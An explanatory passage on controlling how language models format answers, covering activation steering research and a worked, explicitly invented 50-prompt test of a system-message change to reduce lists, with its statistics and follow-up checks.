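Steering requires access to the numbers a model computes internally, called hidden states, so it is normally possible only with open models. Stolfo and colleagues applied it to instructions about format and length in 2024. They ran a model on prompts with and without an instruction, subtracted the hidden states without the instruction from those with it, and added the difference to the model's hidden states as it wrote. This could make a model follow a constraint that was missing from the prompt, and it also improved compliance with constraints stated in the prompt.

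Later results show that steering is hard to control precisely. Merzouk and colleagues used it to shift the average length of answers, which is a much weaker form of control than holding each answer to a word limit. Strong steering can also ruin the text, as it did when Balp-Straffon and colleagues tried to use it to settle conflicts between instructions. Steering against lists will probably discourage them even when the user asks for one, unless the software turns it off for that request. Most developers will find an instruction easier to write, check and undo.

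### A check on 50 prompts

Suppose a developer finds that an assistant uses too many lists and adds this sentence to the system message: "Write in paragraphs unless the content is a sequence of steps or a comparison." The developer collects 50 real requests, sorts them by the layout that suits each one, and generates two answers to each, one with the old system message and one with the new. The results below are invented.

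| Type of request | Prompts | Lists before | Lists after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice or explanation | 25 | 20 | 4 |
| Steps or comparison | 15 | 15 | 13 |
| User asks for a list | 10 | 10 | 9 |

For advice and explanation, the share of answers with a list fell from 80% to 16%, or 64 points. Because each prompt has one answer with the new sentence and one without it, the developer should look at the prompts whose result changed. Suppose 17 lost their list and one gained a list. If the new sentence had no effect, gains and losses would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 7,000 tests. The 64-point drop has a 95% margin of error of about ±22 points, so the sentence clearly works, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

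Some answers would have changed even with the old system message. Qiu and colleagues found that repeated answers differed in their use of lists 7.2% of the time. At that rate, about two of these 25 prompts would differ. Running the old system message twice would show how much the developer's own model varies.

In the other rows, the developer wants the numbers to stay the same. Two fewer lists among the steps and comparisons could be chance. One user asked for a list and didn't get one, which is more serious than a single case would usually be, because the new sentence makes no exception for such requests. Adding "or the user asks for a list" would fix this. The developer should then repeat the test with new prompts, since wording fitted to these 50 may do less well on others.

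The developer should also check the change for side effects. A program can compare the median answer length before and after the change and flag answers that end mid-sentence. Someone who doesn't know which version wrote which answer should read each pair and note whether either answer leaves out something the user requested.

Fifty prompts are too few to rule out rare problems. If none of the new answers is cut off, the true rate could still be about 6%. If the rate were the 0.6% that Alyosify and colleagues measured with an instruction alone, fifty prompts would produce a cut-off answer only about a quarter of the time, so monitoring has to continue after release. In June 2025, OpenAI deployed a version of its o4-mini model intended to improve answer length, then withdrew it less than a week later because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags.
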